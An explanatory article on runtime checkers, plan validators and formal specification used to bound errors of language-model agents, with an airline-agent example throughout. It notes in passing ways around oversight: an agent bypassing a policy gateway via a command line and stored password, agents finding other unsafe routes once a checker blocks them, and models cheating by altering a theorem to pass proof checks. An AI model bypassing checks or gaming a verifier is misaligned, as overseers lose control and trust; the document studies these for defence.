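# Formal verification and runtime checkers that bound the errors of probabilistic AI planners

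## What a checker around a probabilistic planner does

A runtime checker is a small deterministic program that tests each action a planner proposes against written rules and lets only the actions that satisfy them take effect. The planner may be a language-model agent, a learned controller, or any other component whose errors people can describe only statistically. When the checker rejects an action, a simpler action or procedure, called the fallback, takes over. Engineers also call the checker a monitor, guard, shield or enforcer. Because the checker is small, they can often formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that it does what its specification requires, but such a proof is usually infeasible for the planner.

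One reason to use a checker is that small error rates compound over many steps. If errors are independent, a planner that errs once in 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, because 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, reports that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business AWS, used this calculation in December 2026 to introduce Greenlight, a checking service for software agents. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the general formula, p^H, for the probability of completing H steps without an error at a per-step accuracy of p. This probability falls to a chosen level s after H = ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it falls to 50% after about 693 steps. To complete 1,000 steps with 99% probability, the planner would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

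The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, that one error does not make the next more likely, and that the planner never repairs a mistake. It fits real agents badly. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on chains of dependent web-service tasks. From the success rates on single tasks, the formula predicted that 41.4% of 20-task chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark does not recheck every intermediate result in a chain when grading. The rest plausibly arises because a model that succeeds at the early tasks in a given setting tends to succeed at the later ones too.

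Researchers also dispute whether the risk of failure stays constant through a task. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that it is roughly constant, which would give each agent a half-life. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that he has since dropped the idea because later fits show the failure rate falling as a task goes on. The same paper warns that averaging easy and hard tasks together can alone produce such a fall.

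The 37% is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast. But even when errors are correlated, the expected number of errors is still the number of decisions times the error rate. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Bice of AWS gives the example of an airline that makes 100,000 booking changes a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 passengers. A checker can help without making the planner more accurate, because it keeps some of the errors from reaching the booking system.

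### A car and an airline agent

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle. The planner, perhaps a neural network, proposes an acceleration several times a second. The checker uses the car's speed and distance from the obstacle to calculate whether the car could still brake in time if it followed the proposal until the next one. If so, the checker allows the proposal; otherwise, the fallback applies the brakes.

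The checker has to test whether the vehicle can still stop, because a test for contact would come too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can't be saved by any control input. The paper therefore separates the states that break no constraint now from the smaller set of states from which the system can keep satisfying the constraint indefinitely. "The car can still stop" is an invariant, a condition that, once true, stays true under every action the checker permits.

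The software example comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite in which language-model agents act as customer-service staff under a written policy. Its airline agent may not cancel a reservation once the passenger has flown any part of it, and must transfer the customer to a human instead. Otherwise, it may cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the passenger has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The booking interface doesn't enforce these rules, and the policy requires the agent to make sure they are met before calling it.

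When the agent proposes a cancellation, a checker in front of that interface fetches the reservation. If it finds a flown segment, it rejects the call and triggers the transfer to a human. Each such condition is a rule, a property precise enough for a machine to decide whether a proposal satisfies it, and the set of rules is the specification. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a caller who booked by accident, which is not a valid ground for cancelling, and then falsely claims a change of plans. A persuadable agent may give in, but a checker that decides from the cabin class and the booking time will reach the same verdict however the caller words the request. The insurance condition is harder to check because it depends on the passenger's reason, which the checker can get only from the conversation.

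How much such a checker helps depends on how often the planner breaks the rules. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) built a gate from this airline policy in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* The gate raised the average success rate of a 235-billion-parameter agent from 0.39 to 0.54. It made no difference for a 35-billion-parameter agent that rarely violated the policy.

When the airline checker rejects a call, the reservation stays as it was, but a car is still moving when its checker rejects a plan, so its fallback has to act in time.

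### When checking is easier than planning

At the launch of Greenlight, Garman gave the example of a family of four whose flight has been cancelled. To find them new seats, the planner has to search flights, connections, fares and seat maps for a good option among very many. The checker tests only the booking the planner proposes, and only for the properties in its rules. For example, it can confirm that all four names are on the same flight by comparing four entries.

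That narrowness makes proof feasible. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety part of a controller does not have to meet the performance goals, that verifying it gets no harder as the planner grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when they change the planner. The planner can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system did not need a model of why the pilot had stopped flying. AWS states the same requirement for software in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, which says that the rules must be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

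Sometimes a checker's test takes a lot of computation. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, De Niza, Andersson and Moreno kept a small drone inside a virtual fence with a checker that ran a general-purpose logic solver during flight. The logic was sound, but even after much tuning they never obtained a guaranteed upper limit on the solver's running time, so they needed a second, timed component that made the drone hover whenever the answer was late.

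Rules that depend on meaning are even harder to check. The same airline policy forbids "subjective recommendations" and adding checked bags that the user does not need, and a checker cannot test for either by comparing database fields. Zhang and colleagues had this problem on a different benchmark, PM-Bench, where the right moment to act depends on recognising a cue in free text. Their gate enforced a language model's reading of the cue, and a 35-billion-parameter agent did worse with the gate than without it. If a rule requires the best available route, the checker may have to redo the planning.

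### The checker's own errors

A checker makes a false acceptance when it lets through an unsafe proposal and a false rejection when it blocks a safe one. If fog hides the obstacle from the car's sensors, the checker computes a comfortable gap and wrongly lets the car accelerate toward the obstacle. If the sensors register a drifting plastic bag as an obstacle, the car brakes unnecessarily. The airline checker makes a false acceptance when the reservation record does not yet show that the passenger has flown the first leg. It makes a false rejection when it turns away an insured passenger with a valid medical reason because it has no field for reasons.

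The words "in fact" matter. They measure the verdict against the world, and a checker can apply its rules flawlessly and still accept something dangerous, because the rules omit a hazard or the inputs are wrong. Everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold makes up the trusted base: the checker, the compiler that translated it, the hardware, the inputs, the rules and the fallback. The planner stays outside, which is the attraction of the whole design. (Hobbs and colleagues add that a checker does not remove the need for some confidence in the planner.)

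Vendors tend to state the guarantee without the trusted base. ITWeb reports Garman as saying that agents under Greenlight never break their specified rules, a claim that covers only the rules that have been specified. Bice was more careful in Computertrends, saying that the proof holds only for the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS says of a related product that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy.

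### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide the properties of a running system into safety and liveness, terms Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. A safety property holds if something bad never happens, such as the car hitting the obstacle or the agent canceling a part-flown booking. A liveness property holds if something good eventually happens, such as the car arriving or the caller's valid cancellation going through.

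A breach of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment and can't be undone. A checker that examines every step can therefore block the step that would cause the breach, if it recognises that step in time. A liveness property has no such moment, because the cancellation might still come however long the caller has waited. Adding a ten-minute deadline would make it a safety property, since the deadline expires at a definite moment. Zhang and colleagues note that, in practice, a monitor that can only block actions cannot force one, a limit that goes back to older theory on security monitors. The airline checker therefore cannot make the agent carry out a correct cancellation, even if it blocks every wrong one.

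A checker that rejects everything is safe wherever doing nothing is safe, but it is useless because no passenger can ever get a booking cancelled. It makes no false acceptances, so it would look excellent on a count of blocked violations. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, ask for separate measures of safety and task completion because stopping can preserve safety while preventing completion. The safe success rate combines the two by measuring the share of tasks that the system completes correctly without breaking a rule. A checker that rejects everything scores zero on any set of tasks that require an action.

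### Three moments to check

Engineers can check before deployment, before a plan starts, or before each action, and each choice catches errors that the others miss.

A proof before deployment covers every case in the model of the system, including cases nobody thought to test. Such proofs are usually about the checker and its rules. Hobbs and colleagues mention notable efforts to prove neural-network controllers safe, but say that the complexity of these systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. The method already works for rules in commercial products. The AWS article on Cedar, a language for access rules, shows a refund rule that requires a customer to be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once. An automatic analysis proves that this rule can never allow anything, so the rule's author can change the mistaken "and" to "or" before any agent runs.

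A plan check examines the whole sequence of actions before the agent takes the first one. Bice gives the example of a rule that an airline agent must never leave a passenger stranded. Suppose the agent plans to cancel the old booking and then buy seats on another flight. Each call may be permissible by itself, but if the other flight sells out in between, the passenger has no seat. A plan checker can require the agent to buy the new seats before cancelling the old booking. However, the check can be out of date by the time the agent acts, since a seat that was free when the plan passed may have sold.

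Checking each action just before it runs uses the most recent information and provides the last chance to stop a mistake. Greenlight does this, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). It compares every tool call (a request by the agent to an outside program) with the approved policies and blocks those that violate them. It also searches the rules for conflicts beforehand. The service was in preview in December 2026, and Delta Air Lines was among the companies planning to use it, so it has no record in service yet. Checking single actions has the opposite weakness to checking plans. Unless the checker keeps a history, it cannot distinguish a cancellation that leads to a better flight from one that does not.

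### A second model's opinion

Another common safeguard is to have a second language model judge whether the first one behaved well. Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes 13 built-in evaluators that use a language model to judge an agent's responses and write explanations. AWS sells them alongside its rule-based policy check.

The two products give different kinds of assurance. A deterministic check returns the same verdict for the same request, and engineers can analyse it over all possible requests at once. The second model, which acts as a judge, has an error rate that engineers must estimate by sampling, and text that misleads the planner may also mislead the judge. Wan and colleagues list known biases of such judges: they favour answers in certain positions, longer answers, and their own output.

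An independent judge can catch errors that no rule covers, although it cannot provide a bound on how often it will miss an error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These percentages are rough because a language model did the annotating. In one released run, an agent sent its question to the wrong agent and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Such a message need not break any written rule, but an independent judge reading the log might well have noticed the mistake.

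A deterministic checker can still be wrong. Wan and colleagues grade their benchmark with a deterministic program. Before using it, they checked that it failed an empty answer, passed the reference answer and failed a corrupted one. A reviewer then attacked the finished grader, looking for wrong answers it would accept and right answers it would reject. Six attacks succeeded, all by exploiting mistakes in the implementation.

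### Where the design comes from

Control engineers and computer-security researchers arrived at this arrangement separately. Control engineers call it Simplex, an architecture from the 1990s that de Niza and colleagues credit to Seto and co-workers. A monitor lets a complex, capable and untrusted controller run the machine, and switches to a simple, trusted one when the system is in danger of becoming unstable. Hobbs and colleagues treat Simplex as one family of what they call run time assurance. Another family keeps the same controller and changes the planner's command only as much as safety requires.

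In computer security, the forerunner of these checkers is the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. It checks every attempt by a program to reach protected data. No access may bypass it, no program may tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. The AWS gateway for agents follows the same pattern. It sits outside the agent and blocks every tool call by default, but it checks only the traffic that passes through it. An airline agent that also has a command line and a stored database password can bypass the gateway and cancel any booking.

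## Writing the rules the checker enforces

Even a gateway that no call can bypass enforces only the rules written for it. Those rules usually begin as a list of harms or a policy document, and the people writing them have to turn ordinary phrases into conditions a program can evaluate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls this step the bottleneck in making agents safe.

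### From a harm to a condition

It helps to start with a harm that a person would recognise without knowing the software, such as an airline losing money by refunding a partly used ticket. The obvious way for an agent to cause that loss is to cancel the booking, but it could also issue a voucher for the full fare, or swap the return flight for a cheaper one and refund too much. A rule that covers only cancelling would allow the other two actions. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents found other unsafe ways to proceed after a checker had blocked most of their unsafe actions.

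The condition in "Never cancel a booking once a flight has been flown" has at least three readings. The rule could forbid cancelling once any flight on the booking has departed, once the passenger has flown any of the flights, or once the passenger has flown all of them. These readings give different results for a passenger who missed the outbound flight, and only the airline can decide what should happen to that passenger. The examples below assume that the rule applies once the passenger has flown any flight on the booking.

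Every term in the condition must also correspond to something the checker can observe when it decides. For "the passenger has flown", that could be a boarding status on each flight in the reservation record. Whether the record is accurate is a separate problem of choosing inputs. If no such field exists, the rule's author could substitute "the first flight leaves more than an hour from now", because a passenger cannot have flown unless the flight left more than an hour early. This substitute also blocks some harmless cancellations, such as those by passengers whose flight is running late.

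*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the general principle. A condition that the system enforces must be sufficient for the intent, so it may be stricter than the intent but must not admit anything the intent forbids. A condition that the system relies on without checking must be necessary, so it may claim no more than the other party guarantees. For example, suppose the rule's author assumes that the airline marks a flight as flown within ten minutes of boarding. If the update can take an hour, the checker will accept forbidden cancellations until the flight is marked.

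### One sentence as a contract and as a formula

In plain words, the rule is that if the passenger has flown any flight on a reservation, the agent must not cancel that reservation afterwards. A contract attaches the rule to the action itself, as a precondition that must hold before the action and a postcondition that the action then guarantees:

```
cancel(r)
  requires: the passenger has flown no flight on r
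  ensures:  r has the status "cancelled" and its seats are free
```

The checker evaluates the "requires" line against the reservation just before the call. It doesn't need its own memory, because the reservation record already shows which flights the passenger has taken.

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced for reasoning about programs in 1977, describes a whole sequence of steps, called a trace. Let *flown* be true at any step where the passenger flies a flight on the reservation, and let *cancel* be true at any step where the agent cancels it. The rule is then:

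G(flown → G ¬cancel)

G means "at this step and every later one", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The formula therefore means that if the passenger flies at any step, the agent must not cancel at that step or any later one. The logic has no variable for "any reservation", so the checker keeps a separate copy of the formula for each reservation.

Suppose the passenger books at step 1, flies out at step 2 and asks for a refund at step 3, and the agent calls *cancel* at step 4. Because *flown* is true at step 2, the inner G requires *cancel* to be false at steps 2, 3 and 4. The call at step 4 breaks the rule. A checker needs only one bit of memory to catch this, which flips when the passenger first flies. Software can work out the memory needed for any formula of this kind, but in the worst case the number of memory states grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length.

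Dantas and colleagues define plan safety over finite traces because plans end. For example, the rule G(cancel → F refund), where F means "at this step or some later one", requires a refund after every cancellation. On an infinite trace the refund could always still come, but a finite trace that ends without one violates the rule. Similarly, "X refund", where X means "at the next step", is false at the last step because there is no next step. A formula written for infinite traces can therefore mean something different for a plan.

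Temporal logic is more useful when the record does not store the history. Suppose the customer must confirm before the agent cancels anything. The formula is (¬cancel U confirmed) ∨ G ¬cancel, where U means "until" and ∨ means "or". Either the agent does not cancel until the customer has confirmed, or it never cancels. The second half is needed because U alone would require the customer to confirm eventually. A contract can express this rule only if some field records the confirmation.

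### What other rule languages can express

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes which facts each action requires and which it changes. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) sets out the basic version. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions, pre(a), a set of facts it adds, add(a), and a set it deletes, del(a). The action can run only if all of pre(a) is in *s*, and the new state is (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). To encode the airline rule, let the booking start in the state {booked, unflown}. Flying deletes "unflown", and cancelling requires both facts. Once the passenger has flown, the state is {booked}, so no plan can include a cancellation after that.

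An authorization policy allows or denies each request individually, based on who is making it, the action and the resource it affects. In AWS's Cedar language, a rule could forbid the cancel action when the booking includes a flight that has already been flown. A matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, and Cedar denies any request that no rule permits.

| Language | What a rule describes | Difficult to express |
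|---|---|---|
| Contract | One action, with the state before and after it | The order of earlier events, unless the state records it |
| Temporal logic | The order of events in a whole trace | Arithmetic, and rules that compare many bookings |
| Basic PDDL | What each action needs and changes, and the goal | Quantities, deadlines and rules about the route to the goal |
| Authorization policy | One request by one user or agent | Earlier requests and the effects of granting this one |

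Most of the airline's cancellation conditions can be written as a contract or an authorization policy, because the reservation record holds the cabin class, the booking time and the flights taken. The rule against stranding a passenger concerns the order of two calls, so it needs temporal logic or a simulation of the plan in PDDL.

### Translation by language models

Few domain experts can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate ordinary text into formal languages. Planetarium is the best-known benchmark for translation into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. It contains 145,918 planning tasks in English, each paired with a correct PDDL file that gives the starting state and the goal. The tasks come from three standard puzzles about stacking blocks, carrying balls and painting tiles. To grade a model's file, an algorithm turns it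 and the correct file into graphs, fills in any facts that the goal implies, and tests whether renaming the objects would make the graphs match.

In 2024, 96.1% of the files GPT-4o wrote were syntactically valid and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A planner given one of the solvable files would therefore solve the wrong problem about three times in four. The best model that Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned described the right problem in 34.2% of its files.

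These figures are dated and partly reflect a formatting habit. Many errors arose because the models declared object types that the puzzle did not use, and scores rose considerably when the grader ignored those types. *PDDLCoder* (2026) adds that Planetarium assumes a fixed domain, so the model never has to write action preconditions, where a safety rule would usually go. Dantas and colleagues still cite the range from 24.8% to 34.2% in 2026 as their main evidence that specification is the bottleneck, although they note that it comes from one benchmark.

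Newer models do much better on some tasks. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 translated tasks into PDDL for a conventional planner and solved every problem in three of four test sets, and over 90% in the fourth. Those scores measure whether the final plan worked, not whether the translation was faithful. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) measured both. It accepted a file only if the file parsed, fitted the domain, led to a valid plan and satisfied a language model acting as critic. Files produced with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often passed all these tests, but their agreement with the reference files was more variable, especially for problems with times and quantities.

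For temporal logic, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had models translate plans and their goals into a form that could be tested by a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviour for violations. Of the translations the model checker could read, 52.1% of GPT-4o's and 95.9% of GPT-5's gave the right verdict. The checker could not read 6.9% of GPT-5's translations, so GPT-5 got about 89% of all plans right this way. When asked directly whether each plan was valid, it was right 99.6% of the time. On these short puzzles, translation added more errors than the model checker removed. Translation does give people a formula they can inspect and reuse, whereas they have to trust each direct verdict from the model.

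### Redundant translation at AWS

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the system behind AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, which test a chatbot's answers against a written policy. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which experts can correct. For each answer, three models independently translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together, compares the translations. By default, the system reaches a verdict only if all three translations support the same claim, and it approves the answer only if the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises.

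In one test case, a senior with $35.40 wanted to visit a park in the low season. A chatbot answered that this was not enough, because the discounted ticket cost $35.75 with tax. The solver found that the visitor could buy $15 of park credit for $9, accept a smaller discount and pay about $35.34 in total. Two Claude models had endorsed the chatbot's wrong answer.

The main experiment ran 563 questions and answers about policy documents three times each, using policy rules that no human had corrected. In 10 of the 1,689 resulting decisions, the system approved a wrong answer. AWS reports this as 99.4% "soundness", defined as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would therefore score 100%. The 10 wrong approvals were 5.6% of the system's 179 approvals. The system approved only 14.9% of the correct answers.

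The system could not formalize the content in 5 decisions, or 0.3%. It withheld approval far more often, because disagreement between translations also blocks approval. The 85% of correct answers it did not approve include those it classified as ambiguous or as not following from the policy. With a single translation, the system approved 317 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, compared with 169 and 10 when three translations had to agree. Requiring agreement blocked about nine correct answers for each wrong one. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), reported 99.2% soundness and approval of 15.6% of correct answers, so the trade-off hardly changed between versions.

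A checker for tool calls avoids part of this problem. Tool calls arrive as structured data, so only the policy needs translating, and experts can review the translation once, before anyone uses it. AWS tried such a review on Ryanair's refund policy. After several hours of work, the checker approved none of 18 wrong answers, down from 2, and 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25%. With a sample this small, zero wrong approvals is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%, and the reviewers had used some of the test cases while correcting the rules.

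When models share a misunderstanding, agreement between their translations is weak evidence that the translations are correct. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, translate the result back into English, formalize that English again and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. This catches many inconsistencies, but if the first translation drops an exception, an accurate translation back into English will omit it too, and the two formulas will match.

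Acar and Goldweber ask a language model narrower questions. Their example is the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". Candidate rules might demand a certificate and a signed payment permission, a certificate alone, or any valid credential. A solver orders the candidates from strict to lenient. The method starts from a rule strict enough for the intent and moves to a more lenient one only if the model judges that the extra cases it allows still satisfy the sentence. Only a wrong "yes" can let a violation through, because a wrong "no" leaves the rule stricter than necessary. For the airline sentence, moving from "any flight has departed" to "the passenger has flown" lets in passengers who missed their flights, which is the case to ask the airline about.

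In 20 cases that experts judged, this method never chose a rule that was too weak, whereas taking the most common translation produced one that was too weak in 25% of cases. When Acar and Goldweber removed the ordering and asked the same model about each candidate as a whole, the method made an unsafe choice in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. The guarantee still depends on the model's answers. The researchers confirmed three unsafe choices among 152 further statements, but they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged, so there may have been more.

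### Why a proof does not validate the rule

A proof about a checker shows that every action the checker accepts satisfies the rule. Safety also requires that actions satisfying the rule do not cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A solver can't prove this second claim because the claim compares a formula with what people want, and the solver has no formal statement of what people want.

Suppose someone writes "all flights" in the airline rule where the airline meant "any flight". Even if engineers prove that the checker implements this rule perfectly, it will accept the cancellation of every half-used return ticket. Tests that software generates from the rule will also pass, because they contain the same mistake. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. Ramani and colleagues saw a version of it in GPT-5's formal models, some of which passed verification without fully reflecting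 what the original plan was meant to do. The proof can even make matters worse if reviewers stop checking the rule because of it.

### Catching a wrong rule

Domain experts who cannot read a formula can usually judge a concrete case, such as whether an agent may cancel a trip for a passenger who has flown out but not back. A solver can search the rules for such cases. AWS's system does this and works out what the rules imply for each case, so if an expert disagrees with the result, the fault must be in the rules. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found that concrete counterexamples were the most effective feedback for repairing a model's answers about medical-device requirements, and that translating a requirement several times exposes ambiguity.

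*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that summarizes in readable form which requests a cloud access policy allows. In the paper's user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of judging a policy change.

A new rule can be tested against logs of ordinary work. Suppose airline staff completed 20,000 cancellations last year and the rule would have rejected 300 of them. Someone can read those 300 and decide whether the staff or the rule was wrong. This is a good way to find false rejections, but it is less useful for finding false acceptances, because competent staff rarely make forbidden cancellations and the log may contain few of them.

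Testers can fill that gap with deliberately broken plans. They take an acceptable plan and introduce one fault, such as cancelling the old booking before buying the new seats, or changing the reservation number to that of a booking with a flight already flown. If the checker accepts the broken plan, a rule is missing or too weak. Testers can also break the rule, for example by deleting one of its conditions, and run the tests again. If all the tests still pass, none of them depends on that condition. An and colleagues built the wrong answers in their benchmark in a similar way, by removing conditions, reversing claims and combining contradictory ones. They warn that these artificial errors may differ from the ones language models make.

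Some rules pass every test because they never apply. The formula G(flown → G ¬cancel) is true of any trace in which *flown* is never true. If the database stores the status as "USED" and the checker looks for "FLOWN", the rule will hold on every log and block nothing. To detect this, the rule's author should require at least one test in which the passenger has flown and the checker rejects a cancellation. AWS's system warns users when a premise or conclusion is always true or always false, regardless of the policy. If a translation makes a claim's premises impossible, the system also doesn't count it as support for the claim, since anything follows from a contradiction.

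Finally, the author can go through the policy clause by clause and record which rule implements each one, with a case the rule should allow and a case it should reject. The airline's ban on subjective recommendations would have no rule, so someone would have to decide whether a person or a second model should watch for breaches. This work is laborious for long documents. AWS's system turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Exceptions need extra attention because they may be far from the clause they modify. Ryanair's policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and only later makes exceptions. The automatic translation missed this connection and produced two conflicting rules for passengers denied boarding. A test case with such a passenger exposed the conflict.

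## Checking a whole plan before it runs

Once the rules are precise, a checker can apply them to a complete plan before the agent acts. Researchers in automated planning have long checked conventional planners' output this way, and they call the checker a plan validator.

### Simulating each step

A validator starts from the initial state s₀ and works through the plan a₁, …, aₙ, using each action's PDDL preconditions and effects. At step i it tests whether pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁. If so, it applies the action's effects to get the next state, sᵢ. The plan is valid if every step passes and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

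Suppose a passenger with prepaid bags wants to change flights. The goal is an active new booking with the bags on it, and a cancelled old booking. An agent proposes four steps:

| Step | Requires | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | old booking active, seat free, card valid |
| 1. Hold the new seat | seat free | old booking active, seat held, card valid |
| 2. Cancel the old booking | old booking active | old booking cancelled, seat held, card valid |
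| 3. Buy the new seat | seat held, card valid | old booking cancelled, new booking active, card valid |
| 4. Move the bags | old booking active, new booking active | none: the precondition fails |

The validator rejects the plan at step 4, because the airline can move bags only between two active bookings and step 2 cancelled one of them. A checker that looked at step 2 alone would have found nothing wrong. The same four actions work if the agent holds the new seat, buys it, moves the bags and then cancels the old booking.

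Validating an n-step plan takes little computation because it needs only n precondition checks and one goal check. Finding a plan is much harder, since just 50 true-or-false facts can combine into 2^50 states, or about 10^15.

A plan can reach its goal and still break a rule along the way. For a passenger without bags, the plan "hold, cancel, buy" would reach its goal, and a basic validator would accept it. But after step 2 the passenger has no booking, which breaks the rule against stranding people. The simulation produces every intermediate state, so a checker can also test each one for an invariant such as "the passenger has at least one active booking".

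### A validator proved correct

The validator is part of the trusted base, since a bug in it could let a broken plan through. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, showed that existing validators had bugs. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs, to define what a valid plan means for a fragment of PDDL. The fragment includes object types and preconditions with "or", "not", "if … then" and equality. They then wrote an efficient validator and proved in Isabelle that it agrees with the definition.

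Users of the validator can therefore read a short definition instead of a long program. They also have to trust Isabelle, but only a small part of it. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) explains that every theorem has to pass through a small kernel that implements the rules of logic. A bug in the surrounding tools can cause a proof to be rejected, but it cannot produce a false theorem.

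Proving a validator correct matters more for richer planning languages, where actions take time and overlap. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) points out that a validator for such plans is complicated software, which undermines the reason for trusting it. The paper presents a verified validator for the temporal part of PDDL and finds it practical in a comparison with VAL, a standard unverified validator.

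None of these proofs shows that the action descriptions are accurate. If the PDDL file omits that cancelling deactivates the old booking, even a perfect validator will accept the faulty plan above.

### Proving that no plan exists

Simulating a plan shows whether it works, but when the claim is that no plan exists, there is nothing to simulate. Suppose the passenger in the example can pay only with the credit the airline issues for cancelling the old ticket. The passenger must then cancel the old booking before buying the new seat, but moving the bags requires both bookings to be active, so no order of the steps works.

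A short condition is enough to prove this: the bags are not on the new booking, and if the old booking is active, there is neither credit nor a new booking. A planner can output this condition as a certificate, and a simple program can then check that the initial state satisfies it, that every action possible in a state that satisfies the condition keeps it true, and that no goal state satisfies it. The condition passes all three checks in the passenger's case, so no plan can reach the goal.

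Eriksson, Röger and Helmert introduced certificates of unsolvability for classical planning in 2017. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes these certificates as suitable for very diverse planning algorithms, and addresses the related claim that a plan has the lowest possible cost. The planner outputs a plan and a certificate. A validator checks the plan and calculates its cost, and a separate program uses the certificate to confirm that no plan has a lower cost. Most of this second check is a proof about linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, which the existing proof checker VeriPB can process.

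These certificates are useful because planners do make false claims of this kind. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and a colleague proved that a translation of planning problems into logic was correct, then used it to test a leading planner. They found that the planner sometimes wrongly claimed that a problem had no solution of a certain length. An airline agent that made a mistake like that would turn away a customer whose request was possible.

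The program that checks the certificate can itself be formally verified. The package index for Lean, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle, includes *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, which was written and verified in Lean. In the worst case, however, a certificate's length grows exponentially with the size of the problem, which limits the use of certificates in practice.

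### A language model in the loop

In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, which combines a language model with external checkers. The language model writes a candidate plan. A set of critics, including at least one sound checker such as a validator, examines the plan, and a controller turns their feedback into a new prompt. This repeats until all the critics that test correctness accept a plan or the attempts run out.

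Every plan that leaves the loop has passed the validator, however unreliable the model is, but the loop doesn't guarantee that any plan will pass. A model that keeps cancelling the old booking first will use up its attempts without producing a valid plan. Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* that a plan is only as valid as the description of the actions.

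Retrying also gives a flawed checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose 20% of the model's attempts are valid, and the checker accepts all of those and 1% of the invalid ones. About 4% of the accepted plans will then be wrong (0.008/0.208). If only 2% of the attempts are valid, about 33% of the plans accepted by the same checker will be wrong (0.0098/0.0298). A weak planner that retries therefore needs a much better checker than a strong planner does.

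*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to guarantee that a plan will pass its check. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a program to solve every problem in a domain, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels, instead of writing individual plans. The model then had to prove in Lean that, for any problem meeting stated constraints, the program's plan can run and reaches the goal. It succeeded in 12 of 13 standard domains, taking 9 to 54 minutes for each. In the other, Transport, the program solved every easy and medium test problem, but the model could not complete the proof.

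Language models sometimes cheat in such tasks, for example by changing the theorem into one that is easier to prove. Stein and colleagues therefore checked that the theorem was unchanged and that the proof used no extra assumptions, and they rebuilt the whole file before accepting the proof. The result is impressive, but the model started from written strategies that earlier work had produced, and people had already proved by hand that such strategies were complete in every domain except Rovers.

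### Plans that branch

These methods assume that the checker can predict the state after every action. This is often impossible with an airline agent's plan. The agent has to look up a reservation to find out when the passenger booked, and the right next step depends on the answer. The plan therefore needs branches, and the checker has to consider all of them.

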